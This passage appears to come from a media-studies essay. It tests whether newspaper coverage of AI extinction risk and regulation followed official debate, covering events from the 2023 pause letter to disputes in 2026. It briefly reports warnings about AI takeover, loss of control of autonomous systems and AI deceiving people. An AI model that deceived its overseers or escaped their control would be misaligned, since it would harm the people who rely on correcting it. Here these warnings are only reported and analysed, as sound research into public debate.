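American officials had not split over it. On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the president's press secretary whether the White House would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. She referred him to principles that the administration had published in October. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. She and the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy said. She replied that there was a comprehensive process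 in place.

The Independent reported the laughter, and Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* described the White House as largely on the sidelines. The article also mentioned a growing debate among lawmakers, but it was about whether Congress should intervene in AI, not whether AI could kill everyone. On 4 April a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous. He answered, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

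By then the Times had printed the case for extinction risk and the Financial Times had reported the demand for a pause, while the government's answer was partly a joke. This is poor evidence for the strict version. Although the Times articles were opinion pieces, Bennett applied his rule to opinion pages too, and Klein was one of the paper's regular columnists. The evidence doesn't count against the broad version, because insiders had publicly disagreed about extinction since at least 2014.

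### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of the 2018 award, resigned from Google in spring 2023. He told The New York Times, which reported his departure on 1 May, that part of him now regretted his life's work. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google while he worked there.

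The split became public in the same article that covered it, so this case can't show which came first. But Hinton had standing before reporters took an interest in his fears, so he is a better test of the broad version than Hawking was. Hinton had also changed sides, and now disagreed with LeCun, his old colleague, about the danger from systems that all three prizewinners had helped make possible.

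Hinton received a respectful hearing around the world without an investigation or court case behind him. In Bennett and colleagues' account of the Iraq years, dissenting officials usually needed that kind of backing. Hinton may be a special case, since he accused nobody of wrongdoing and said Google had acted responsibly. An employee who accuses a company of wrongdoing gives it a reason to fight back, as Gebru's experience suggests.

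### The Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, quoted a statement Altman had written years earlier that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned the extinction claim into a more familiar worry by suggesting that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus told the senators he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and only then did Altman say he feared that his industry would do significant harm to the world.

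The witnesses disagreed more than the senators did. Altman and Marcus wanted a new agency, and Altman wanted it to license the most capable models. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Senators from both parties largely agreed that Congress had been too slow to deal with social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

The order of events was different for regulation than for extinction. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called for a federal AI agency in The New York Times in January, four months before the three witnesses argued about the idea at the hearing. The official's proposal came first, as Bennett would expect.

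### Twenty-two words

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak had thus agreed a statement with the companies building AI that it might threaten human existence, and no minister or leading opposition politician was publicly disputing the idea.

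Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in The New York Times, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio. Good Morning America also named Microsoft's chief technology officer and OpenAI's head of policy research as signatories.

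The sentence was short because its signatories did not agree on much more. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains that they differed about what the threat might look like and how to stop it. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Times that he had not wanted to push for "a very large menu" of interventions. The statement therefore gave newspapers a warning from people with unusual authority about how bad things could get, but no position on what to do. In March the signatories of the pause letter had asked for something that would have cost the companies money, and the chief executives of the three leading laboratories had not signed.

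Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) argued that the letter's lack of detail had probably attracted Altman and Amodei, since its single sentence made their technology seem powerful and left their options open. The article was sceptical about extinction and argued that talk of it drew attention away from propaganda and bias. Four days earlier, Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) had said that worries about existential risk were "becoming harder to ignore" and had mentioned Hinton's departure from Google. Anyone who read both articles would have seen a fair range of opinion.

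The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that on 31 May a reporter asked John Kirby of the National Security Council whether the council took the extinction warning seriously. Kirby talked about promise and peril, mentioned a recent White House meeting with technology executives, and concluded that "we're taking this extremely seriously". Nobody laughed, although the subject had been treated as a joke in the same room two months earlier.

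The comparison is imperfect, because the March question concerned one man's prediction that everyone would die, and the May question concerned a milder sentence that hundreds of specialists had signed. But that difference explains much of the contrast. In May the reporter could ask the question seriously because the heads of the industry had made it respectable, and the official could hardly dismiss people his own government had just invited to a meeting. In Hallin's terms, insiders had moved extinction from deviance to legitimate controversy. Officials then followed the insiders instead of setting the terms for the press.

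This sequence also shows an ambiguity in the strict version. A view can enter official debate without a split if officials begin to voice it together, as Sunak and Kirby did within a week of each other. Bennett's theory would then predict that newspapers would report the view as credible and lose interest in its critics, as they had with domestic opponents of war whenever officials in Washington agreed. Instead, the press printed a wider range of views about extinction than officials expressed. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* built its account of the statement around critics who spoke of exploited labour, stolen data and AI's energy use. That summer The Washington Post still placed the danger at the fringes of tech culture.

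### The summit at Bletchley Park

Sunak used the summer to make AI safety a British cause. In early June one of his advisers said that within two years AI could be powerful enough to kill many people, and many newspapers reported it. Rees, the astronomer who had co-founded the Cambridge centre for existential risk, had long been associated with doom by reporters, but he gave The Independent a moderate view. He said that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not wipe out humanity.

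On 1 and 2 November 2023, ministers, executives and researchers met at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Days earlier, more than a hundred trade unions, charities and researchers had complained in an open letter that the organisers had shut out the people AI was already affecting.

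Officials came closest to public disagreement that year on the summit's first day. Kamala Harris, the American vice president, said in London that threats to the existence of humanity were profound and demanded action. She then asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Sunak had built the summit around the most advanced models, so Harris was disputing his emphasis, though not the possibility of extinction.

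After the summit, Britain's four national academies asked governments to address both AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods and longer-term concerns about existential risk (Academy of Medical Sciences, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

If Harris's speech counts as the first official split over the importance of extinction, it came more than seven months after Klein's column. No earlier split among senior officials stands out in the 2023 record, although a systematic search of speeches and hearings might find one among legislators. On present evidence, the strict version fails for extinction risk. The broad version still holds, but it was again easy to satisfy, since insiders had been disagreeing for years.

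The timing doesn't rule out a common cause, either. ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressed columnists, scientists and ministers in the same few months. Hinton said the abilities of these systems had changed his mind. If the chatbots alarmed everyone directly, newspapers might have treated extinction as credible in 2023 even if Hinton had stayed at Google and nobody had written a letter. The early columns fit that explanation better than the idea that the press waited for a cue from elites.

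### Whose warnings the press amplified

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written a book on media criticism of big technology companies, thinks reporters gave a small community far too much credence. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* she traces the warnings to two overlapping movements. Rationalists, many of whom gathered on the online forum LessWrong, try to improve their reasoning and have feared advanced AI since Yudkowsky began writing about it. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and time, and many concluded that even a small chance of extinction justified devoting a large share of both to the problem. According to Weiss-Blatt, three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, made hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI possible. The Future of Life Institute received more than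 half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. She objects that reporters quoted warnings from these circles without telling readers where they came from or who had funded them.

She also describes a commercial motive. A Guardian journalist said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. Ian Hogarth, an investor whose essay on "God-like AI" appeared in the Financial Times in April, said it was the most read story on the site that day. Popularity helps explain why editors kept returning to the subject, but not why they treated it as credible, since implausible stories might also attract readers.

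If many of the 350 signatories had learned to fear AI from the same few writers, their signatures were not 350 independent judgements and should have carried less weight, and readers should have been told so. But some of Weiss-Blatt's own evidence weakens the picture of a fringe capturing the press. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, by 2023 the people who decided what those companies built held these ideas. The broad version predicts that reporters who follow power would print them for that reason alone.

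Andrea Horváthová's master's thesis at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), offers some support for Weiss-Blatt. Horváthová closely reads selected British articles on AI as an existential risk and argues that the media helped to construct a technological myth. She chose articles that marked significant moments in the debate, so they are probably more dramatic than a typical week's coverage.

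Nielsen grants that some outlets favour stories about killer robots, but argues that AI coverage as a whole follows industry and is mostly positive. He and Weiss-Blatt interpret the same British headlines from the first months of 2023 differently. Weiss-Blatt emphasises that only 13 per cent concerned helpful or positive uses of AI, whereas Nielsen quotes the study's description of headlines swinging between promise and danger. Both could be right about 2023 if Weiss-Blatt means the tone of headlines and Nielsen means who supplied the stories, since an industry source such as Altman both announced products and warned of extinction.

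The opposing case is that newspapers reported a real division among leading scientists, and would have misinformed readers by leaving out either camp. The Fortune article of 26 May described a 2022 survey in which about half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, possibly including extinction, while a quarter put it at zero. Only about one in six of those invited had replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the survey shows wide disagreement among specialists. The Turing Award winners were also divided, with Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other. Andrew Ng, who had made light of such fears in 2015, wrote in his newsletter that he respected the scientists who had signed the May statement, but in *Existential Risk?* he said he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

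On this account, reporters followed people who knew the subject rather than people with power over the outcome, a pattern Zaller and Chiu call source indexing. The survey's date is a problem for this account, because researchers were already divided in the summer of 2022, when the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied had gone a year with hardly any mention of extinction. Between then and May 2023, Hinton and Bengio became more worried, company leaders publicly endorsed the warnings, and millions of people used ChatGPT. Expert disagreement alone was not enough to produce much coverage, and fame and executive power, or simply a product that everyone could try, seem to have made the difference.

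### Were the critics quoted as often?

None of the studies described here counted how often reporters quoted signatories versus researchers who thought present harms mattered more, but there is some indirect evidence.

Critics of the extinction statement were easy to find. On 30 May the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that sends journalists comments from scientists, circulated reactions to it. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London agreed that people should discuss extinction, but thought the most severe and immediate risks came from human short-sightedness, such as using AI to spread plausible fake content. Another researcher thought the signatories should be more specific about what they feared. Mermin showed that reporters covering wars had ignored critics they could have called. A newspaper that ignored critics of the extinction statement would have had even less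 excuse, because the Centre had already sent their comments to journalists.

Present harms got more coverage than extinction. In the Swedish opinion pages, Bruinsma and colleagues classified 31 articles as arguing mainly about short-term risk, 11 about long-term risk and 32 about neither. The rise after ChatGPT was steepest for short-term risk. Allaham and colleagues had found the same imbalance in news articles from 27 countries. But counting articles by subject doesn't show how often critics of the extinction warnings got to answer the signatories, because an article about biased software may quote none of those critics and an article about extinction may quote a dozen.

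Stories about extinction itself probably favoured those who raised it. Nerlich found that the main figures in British articles on AI and existential risk had been Rees, Bostrom and Musk, with Hinton and Altman joining them in 2023. Her search required the words "existential risk", a phrase that came from people worried about it, so it would have missed articles by critics who avoided the phrase. This exaggerates the imbalance, but an event such as the 30 May statement also creates one, because reporters covering an announcement usually lead with the people who made it and give critics a paragraph of reaction.

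João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three papers carried comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change and shared an assumption that AI would inevitably transform society, although nobody knew how. They portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens as rivals for control of the technology, so they did not simply repeat what companies told them.

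Magalhães thinks the newspapers nevertheless served the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more room to people who had long called for "radical resistance" to how companies develop and introduce it. Coverage of that demand would be a harder test of indexing than coverage of extinction, because few executives or officials in 2023 wanted the public to refuse AI altogether. Altman could sign a warning about extinction and still build models, and ministers could repeat the warning while courting his company.

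## Officials divide over AI, January 2024 to June 2026

During 2023 most British and American officials who spoke about AI's dangers said similar things, so newspapers had little official disagreement to follow. Over the next two and a half years, officials argued in public about whether a state should make the largest AI developers guard against catastrophe, whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI, and whether a company may limit how the armed forces use its software. If coverage strictly follows official debate, it should have widened on these questions after officials split and stayed narrow on demands that no official was making.

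### California's catastrophe bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill would have required companies that built the largest AI models to send safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they controlled. It would also have let the attorney general hold them liable for harm. The state assembly approved it on 28 August by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

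The bill divided both the Democratic Party and the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), supporters of the bill included Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety, prominent AI researchers and the newspaper's editorial board. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry asked Newsom to sign it, while the group Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song asking him to veto it. Newsom told the newspaper that with such a bill, a lot depended on how persuasive the last caller had been.

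His reasons for the veto were narrower than those of many opponents. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill selected models by the cost and computing power needed to build them, so a small, specialised model could escape the rules even if it was more dangerous, while a large one would face strict standards for trivial tasks. Newsom wanted rules that took account of where and how people used a system.

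This resembles the pattern Mermin found in war coverage, where officials argued about how to carry out a policy they all accepted. Wiener and Newsom both thought AI could cause a catastrophe, and neither proposed that companies stop building larger models. The Los Angeles Times report of the veto stays within that range. It covers supporters who want protection against future catastrophes, opponents who worry about harm to innovation, and Newsom's preference for a different kind of rule. It quotes no one who considers the catastrophe a fantasy or wants development to halt, although both kinds of people had appeared in newspapers the year before. One article can't represent the whole press, but this one fits what the limits standard predicts.

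Newsom also wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats. That describes the amount of discussion and not its range.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to losing control of autonomous systems, which might lead to human extinction. They pointed out that companies and governments had already acknowledged these risks, and they asked for the freedom to warn the public about them.

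The press reported the warning within a day. The New York Post (2024), a tabloid, quoted the signatories' passage about extinction. *OpenAI, Anthropic & Google DeepMind employees warn about AI risks* (2024), from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reproduces a news report that mentions 13 signatories and describes a less severe danger, that autonomous systems might "cause significant death".

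By then extinction was a familiar subject, and the newer claim was that AI companies were silencing the people who knew most about the dangers. Kelsey Piper of Vox had reported in May that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Senators wrote to OpenAI about these agreements that summer, after both the article and the letter. The press took up this issue before officials did, which counts against the strict version. The broad version is harder to judge, because Piper relied on former employees, and the dispute between the company and its staff became public largely through her work.

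On 17 September William Saunders (2024), one of the signatories, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he resigned from OpenAI because he lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own. He attached the letter to his testimony and praised a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, for an independent oversight body. The AI employees had received worldwide coverage three months before the hearing, so they did not need the official backing that dissenters had needed in the Iraq years. As with Hinton, the press treated working at a leading laboratory as a sufficient credential.

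### Blocking state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Officials fought over the clause until that night. The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who opposed the clause, at one point agreed with its main defender, Ted Cruz, to cut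 the ban to five years and exempt certain laws. Their deal collapsed during the all-night session, and she then helped lead the amendment that removed the clause. The industry was also divided, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued against the ban in The New York Times in June.

The final vote is therefore a poor measure of official disagreement. A study that relied on votes, as Zaller and Chiu's partly did, would record a consensus on 1 July, even though reporters had spent weeks writing about a split.

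The news reports largely covered the dangers politicians had chosen to talk about. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), lost jobs and states' rights as the Republican dissenters' arguments. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Duffy's CNN report, *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, uses state rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes to explain the stakes. The politicians had good reason to choose these present harms, since states had already passed laws against them.

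### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon reached a crisis in late February 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

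Bennett expected journalists to follow officials most closely on military matters. Here the Pentagon's main opponent was Anthropic, whose product the military was using, so a reporter looking for people with power over the outcome had to take both sides seriously. The dispute is therefore a better example of the broad version than Hinton's resignation, because Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, while Hinton had given up his influence at Google.

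The positions were old. Google employees had objected to Project Maven in 2018, and campaigners had been demanding a ban on autonomous weapons for even longer. Members of Congress raised other concerns. One, voiced at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable during the war with Iran, was that a model's standard of "moral" behaviour might keep forces from taking lethal action, according to an article that the Office of Rep. Min republished. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, was concerned about the Trump administration's use of AI in the war. The content analyses described below all sampled articles from before the dispute, so it is unknown whether newspapers covered both concerns.

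### What officials said about extinction

Senators were already discussing AI risk before 2024. On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and three colleagues held a forum on it whose title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023), an analyst at a technology policy think tank, used the phrase "God-like AI" to explain the doomsday scenarios to the senators. Ian Hogarth had made the phrase popular in his Financial Times essay, so in this case the vocabulary passed from a newspaper to politicians.

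Many of the statements that followed reported other people's views. In June 2024 Trump, then a presidential candidate, said in a podcast interview that some people thought AI would take over the human race. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democratic representative, said that experts who had helped create the technology called it an existential threat, and added, "We might want to listen." Her colleague Don Beyer said that Congress could not ignore thoughtful people like Hinton, even if the chance of human extinction was only one in a thousand. Both representatives' remarks appear in the forum post *What Washington Says About AGI*.

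Shortening a quotation can change the position an official appears to hold. At a June 2025 hearing on competition with China, Jill Tokuda, a Democratic representative, told the witness Mark Beall that his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. Transformer's newsletter *Washington is waking up to AGI* kept the reference to his testimony. If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a web page for a book on extinction risk, leaves it out, so the claim appears to be her own. A coder using the web page would record Tokuda as an official who holds this position, while a coder using the newsletter might attribute it only to Beall.

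Some legislators gave warnings of their own. At the hearing where Saunders testified, Blumenthal said that AI as smart as a human was very far from science fiction, and that it could deceive people and have "a mind of its own" in warfare. Brad Sherman, a Democrat, compared humanity's prospects to those of the Neanderthals after our ancestors arrived. Ted Lieu said that AI could literally destroy the world. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said at the June 2025 hearing that the evidence presented had probably scared many committee members. Marjorie Taylor Greene, also a Republican, used the language of extinction to defend states' rights, saying that she would not vote for "the development of skynet" by taking away the states' right to regulate AI.

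Officials who disagreed ranked the risk of extinction below another concern, usually the race with China, but seldom argued that extinction was impossible. Nancy Mace, a Republican, said that other risks would seem tame if America fell behind. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *What Washington Says About AGI* found that members of both parties were preoccupied with China and that most of those with the strongest fears for humanity were Democrats, though the scores are noisy and the group is small.

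By 2025 at the latest, officials were therefore divided over the risk of human extinction from AI, but newspapers had been treating that risk as credible since the spring of 2023. Legislators who raised it were often repeating what insiders had already told the press. The official split came too late to have started the coverage, though it may have affected how much followed.

### Demands with and without official backers

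The proposed ban on state AI laws is the best example in support of the strict version of the claim that news coverage follows official debate. Few people had probably read about the idea in a newspaper before House Republicans put it in a bill. The press then carried arguments on both sides, including a Washington Post opinion piece against the ban by Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas. SB 1047 similarly brought press attention to the idea that a state could hold developers liable for a catastrophe, although Senate witnesses had been discussing regulation of large models since 2023.

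A leading newspaper reported the demand to prohibit superintelligence about eleven months before a prominent American politician adopted it. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did former officials including Susan Rice, once President Obama's national security adviser. The Guardian reported the statement that day with Prince Harry and Meghan in the headline. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, which he did in September 2026.

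That is evidence against the strict version, unless the royal couple's names turned the story into a curiosity. The broad version still holds, because two of the three Turing Award winners supported the demand and other insiders had publicly rejected it. As with Hawking in 2014, fame unconnected to power or expertise probably helped attract coverage.

In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, published by his Senate office, Sanders himself supported his warnings about jobs with predictions by industry insiders, including Musk, Bill Gates and Amodei. A news story that repeated those predictions as part of Sanders' position would be reporting an official's view that drew on the words of the people he wanted to regulate.

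### Whom The New York Times quoted

People outside government and the industry got less coverage. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The remaining third included officials, academics and campaigners. Industry's share was double its share of sources in the six British outlets in 2018, though the two studies cover different newspapers. Civil society organisations supplied only 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned in the New York Times articles.

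The Times also treated the two groups differently. Barakat found that it tended to call people from companies "AI experts" when it quoted them on what a technology could do, but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". An article on technology companies and anti-China feeling in Washington reported warnings from unnamed "civil society groups and academics" that some AI tools could kill jobs, spread disinformation and disrupt elections. Readers learn from such a sentence that critics are worried, but get little reason to agree. A position that appears only in this form barely counts as part of the range of coverage.

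Barakat does not report how many articles or people the study covers, so the percentages may be less firm than they look. The study period ended before California's legislature voted on SB 1047 and before the right-to-warn letter, so the figures describe coverage before these American conflicts. Officials were already acting on AI, however. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, on 13 March 2024.

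A large share of industry sources doesn't prove that coverage is narrow either. On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity, and a story about the lawsuit could quote three people from technology companies who all disagreed with one another. But the companies argue over which of them is building AI more responsibly, and those arguments leave out people who doubt that anyone should be building it. Barakat noticed this pattern in stories that cast Anthropic as the hero and OpenAI as the villain.

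A broader study of leading newspapers is less informative about the range of debate. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, analysed coverage of generative AI, software that produces text or images, in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. The newspapers discussed social and economic effects more often than cultural and political ones, and assigned responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. Both results are consistent with a period in which politicians were arguing about law, but they are almost as consistent with a period of excited business reporting, since new products and investment also count as economic effects.

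### Indonesia: officials and companies in agreement

Indonesia's government, by contrast, was courting the AI industry and had no comparable public dispute over AI's dangers. In *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged*, Tuasikal (2024) coded 777 articles that five Indonesian news sites published between January and June 2024. President Joko Widodo had recently met the heads of Microsoft and Apple to discuss investment and data centres.

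Of the 1,025 sources in these articles, 570 (55.6 per cent) came from business, 168 (16.4 per cent) from government, 134 from universities and research, 110 from the general public and 43 from advocacy groups. About 59 per cent of the articles were about the industry, and only 16 per cent dealt with misuse and regulation. The range also looks narrow because six in ten articles had a single source, usually from business, and an article with one source can hardly report a disagreement.

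Bennett's theory predicts narrow coverage when officials agree. The articles also suggest a simpler cause. Two of the sites printed the same quotation about a bank's chatbot in separate articles, and Tuasikal found many stories that announced new products based only on the company's claims. Reporters with a daily quota of articles and a supply of press releases would produce narrow coverage even if ministers disagreed sharply.

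The differences between the sites support the simpler explanation. More officials did not bring more viewpoints on tvOneNews.com, where government sources slightly outnumbered business ones (41 per cent against 38) but 80 per cent of articles had a single source and none quoted an academic. Academics made up a quarter of the sources on Kompas.com, but they appeared in opinion pieces, and one law professor wrote 11 of the site's 18 opinion pieces. Tuasikal reports no measure of agreement between coders, though telling a company spokesman from a minister takes less judgement than identifying a viewpoint.

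### Differences between countries

The two large studies by Allaham and colleagues cover more places and allow a rough comparison between countries. Neither includes data on what officials in each country said, so testing indexing requires adding that data.

In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found much the same coverage in all six world regions. Societal risks came first in each, with between 43.0 per cent of articles (the Middle East) and 55.6 per cent (Africa), and legal and rights-related risks came second. Governments in these regions disagreed widely about AI, so the similarity fits poorly with the idea that national officials set the agenda. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the influence of technology companies or a shared sense of what makes news could explain it. Their sample may also have exaggerated the similarity, since it contains only free articles in English.

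Coverage of existential risk varied more. The subject appeared in 9.0 per cent of European articles and 6.7 per cent of North American ones. Sunak had made it a British cause in 2023, so the difference would match official debate if British outlets supplied much of the European sample. Right-leaning outlets in Oceania raised it most often, in 23.1 per cent of articles, but the sample contained few articles from those outlets.

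Allaham and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Act, which emphasises fundamental rights, may be one reason left-leaning European outlets raised legal and rights-related risks in 52.1 per cent of their articles. But those outlets made up only 2.5 per cent of the European sample. Across all European articles the figure was 34.3 per cent, barely above North America's 32.9 and below Oceania's 38.3, although neither Australia nor New Zealand had a law like the AI Act. Any influence European politicians had on coverage of rights was too small to show in the average.

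The researchers kept only the categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the cases that human coders found, which left six of twelve. The six they dropped included two that matter for indexing, problems of AI governance and problems of structure and power. Most of the criticism in 2023 that a few companies were gaining too much control would have fallen into those two categories, so the study can't show whether that criticism spread.

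The six-country study's results are similarly mixed. Allaham and colleagues found that malicious use of AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 38.0 per cent of British articles and 31.1 per cent of American ones. The higher British share would fit the idea that coverage follows officials, since British officials had put misuse near the centre of the Bletchley summit. But Australia, which had hosted no such summit, had the highest share, at 38.6 per cent. South African articles raised social, economic and environmental harm most often (44.6 per cent), which the researchers connect to public concern with social justice rather than to ministers' statements.

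India is the clearest mismatch between official debate and news coverage. In February 2024 a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini model gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and the government soon told companies to prevent bias in their models. Yet discrimination and toxic content appeared in only 15.5 per cent of Indian articles, the lowest share of the six countries. An argument that lasts a few weeks hardly moves a 34-month average, though, so comparing national averages is a weak test of a theory about timing.

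### Left- and right-leaning American outlets

For the United States, the six-country study compared 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, grouped by their political ratings on the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Only about 460 of the articles came from outlets rated "right" and about 970 from those rated "left", with the rest nearer the centre. The table shows the share of each group's articles that raised each kind of risk, with examples.

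| Risk | Left | Right | Examples from the left | Examples from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% | AI pushing a far-right agenda on social media | Government making AI "woke" |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% | Mortgage software rejecting applicants of colour; a false arrest after a face-recognition match | Gemini portraying America's founders as people of colour; chatbots favouring the left |
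| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% | | |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% | False claims that mislead voters | AI-generated content distorting elections |

Both sides cover AI bias extensively, but one group of outlets reports that AI discriminates against minorities and the other that it suppresses conservatives. Counting articles about discrimination would show more coverage on the right, while counting positions would show two that rarely appear together. A reader of one outlet could therefore see a narrow range of views even if the press as a whole printed a wide one. Bennett was writing about a few national organisations that other newsrooms followed, and his theory fits less well where audiences follow different leaders.

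Allaham and colleagues note that the right-leaning outlets share their themes, free speech and the culture war, with right-wing politicians. Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies in July 2025, nine months after the sample ended, so the outlets were not following that order. But Republican politicians had for years accused social media companies of bias against conservatives. Reporters and commentators seem to have applied this existing official complaint to a new technology, which is consistent with the strict version.

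Right-leaning outlets paid more attention to the risk of human extinction than left-leaning ones, yet the members of Congress most worried about it are mostly Democrats. If outlets were following the politicians on their own side, left-leaning outlets should have covered it more. The comparison is loose because the articles end in October 2024 and many of the speeches came later. GPT-4o classified both the articles and the speeches, but it scored how worried each politician was and recorded only which risks each article raised.

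Musk's influence may explain part of the mismatch. He had been warning about extinction since 2014, and by 2024 he was a hero to much of the American right and a supporter of SB 1047. Right-leaning outlets that followed his lead would be siding with an insider over their own party's legislators. The studies did not count whom these articles quoted, so this is a guess, but anyone with the articles could check it.

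### Do readers lose interest in present harms?

Since 2023, critics of the extinction warnings had feared that the warnings would draw attention away from harms such as bias and fraud. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on readers between February and June 2024, while SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature. Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with a few lines of text, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

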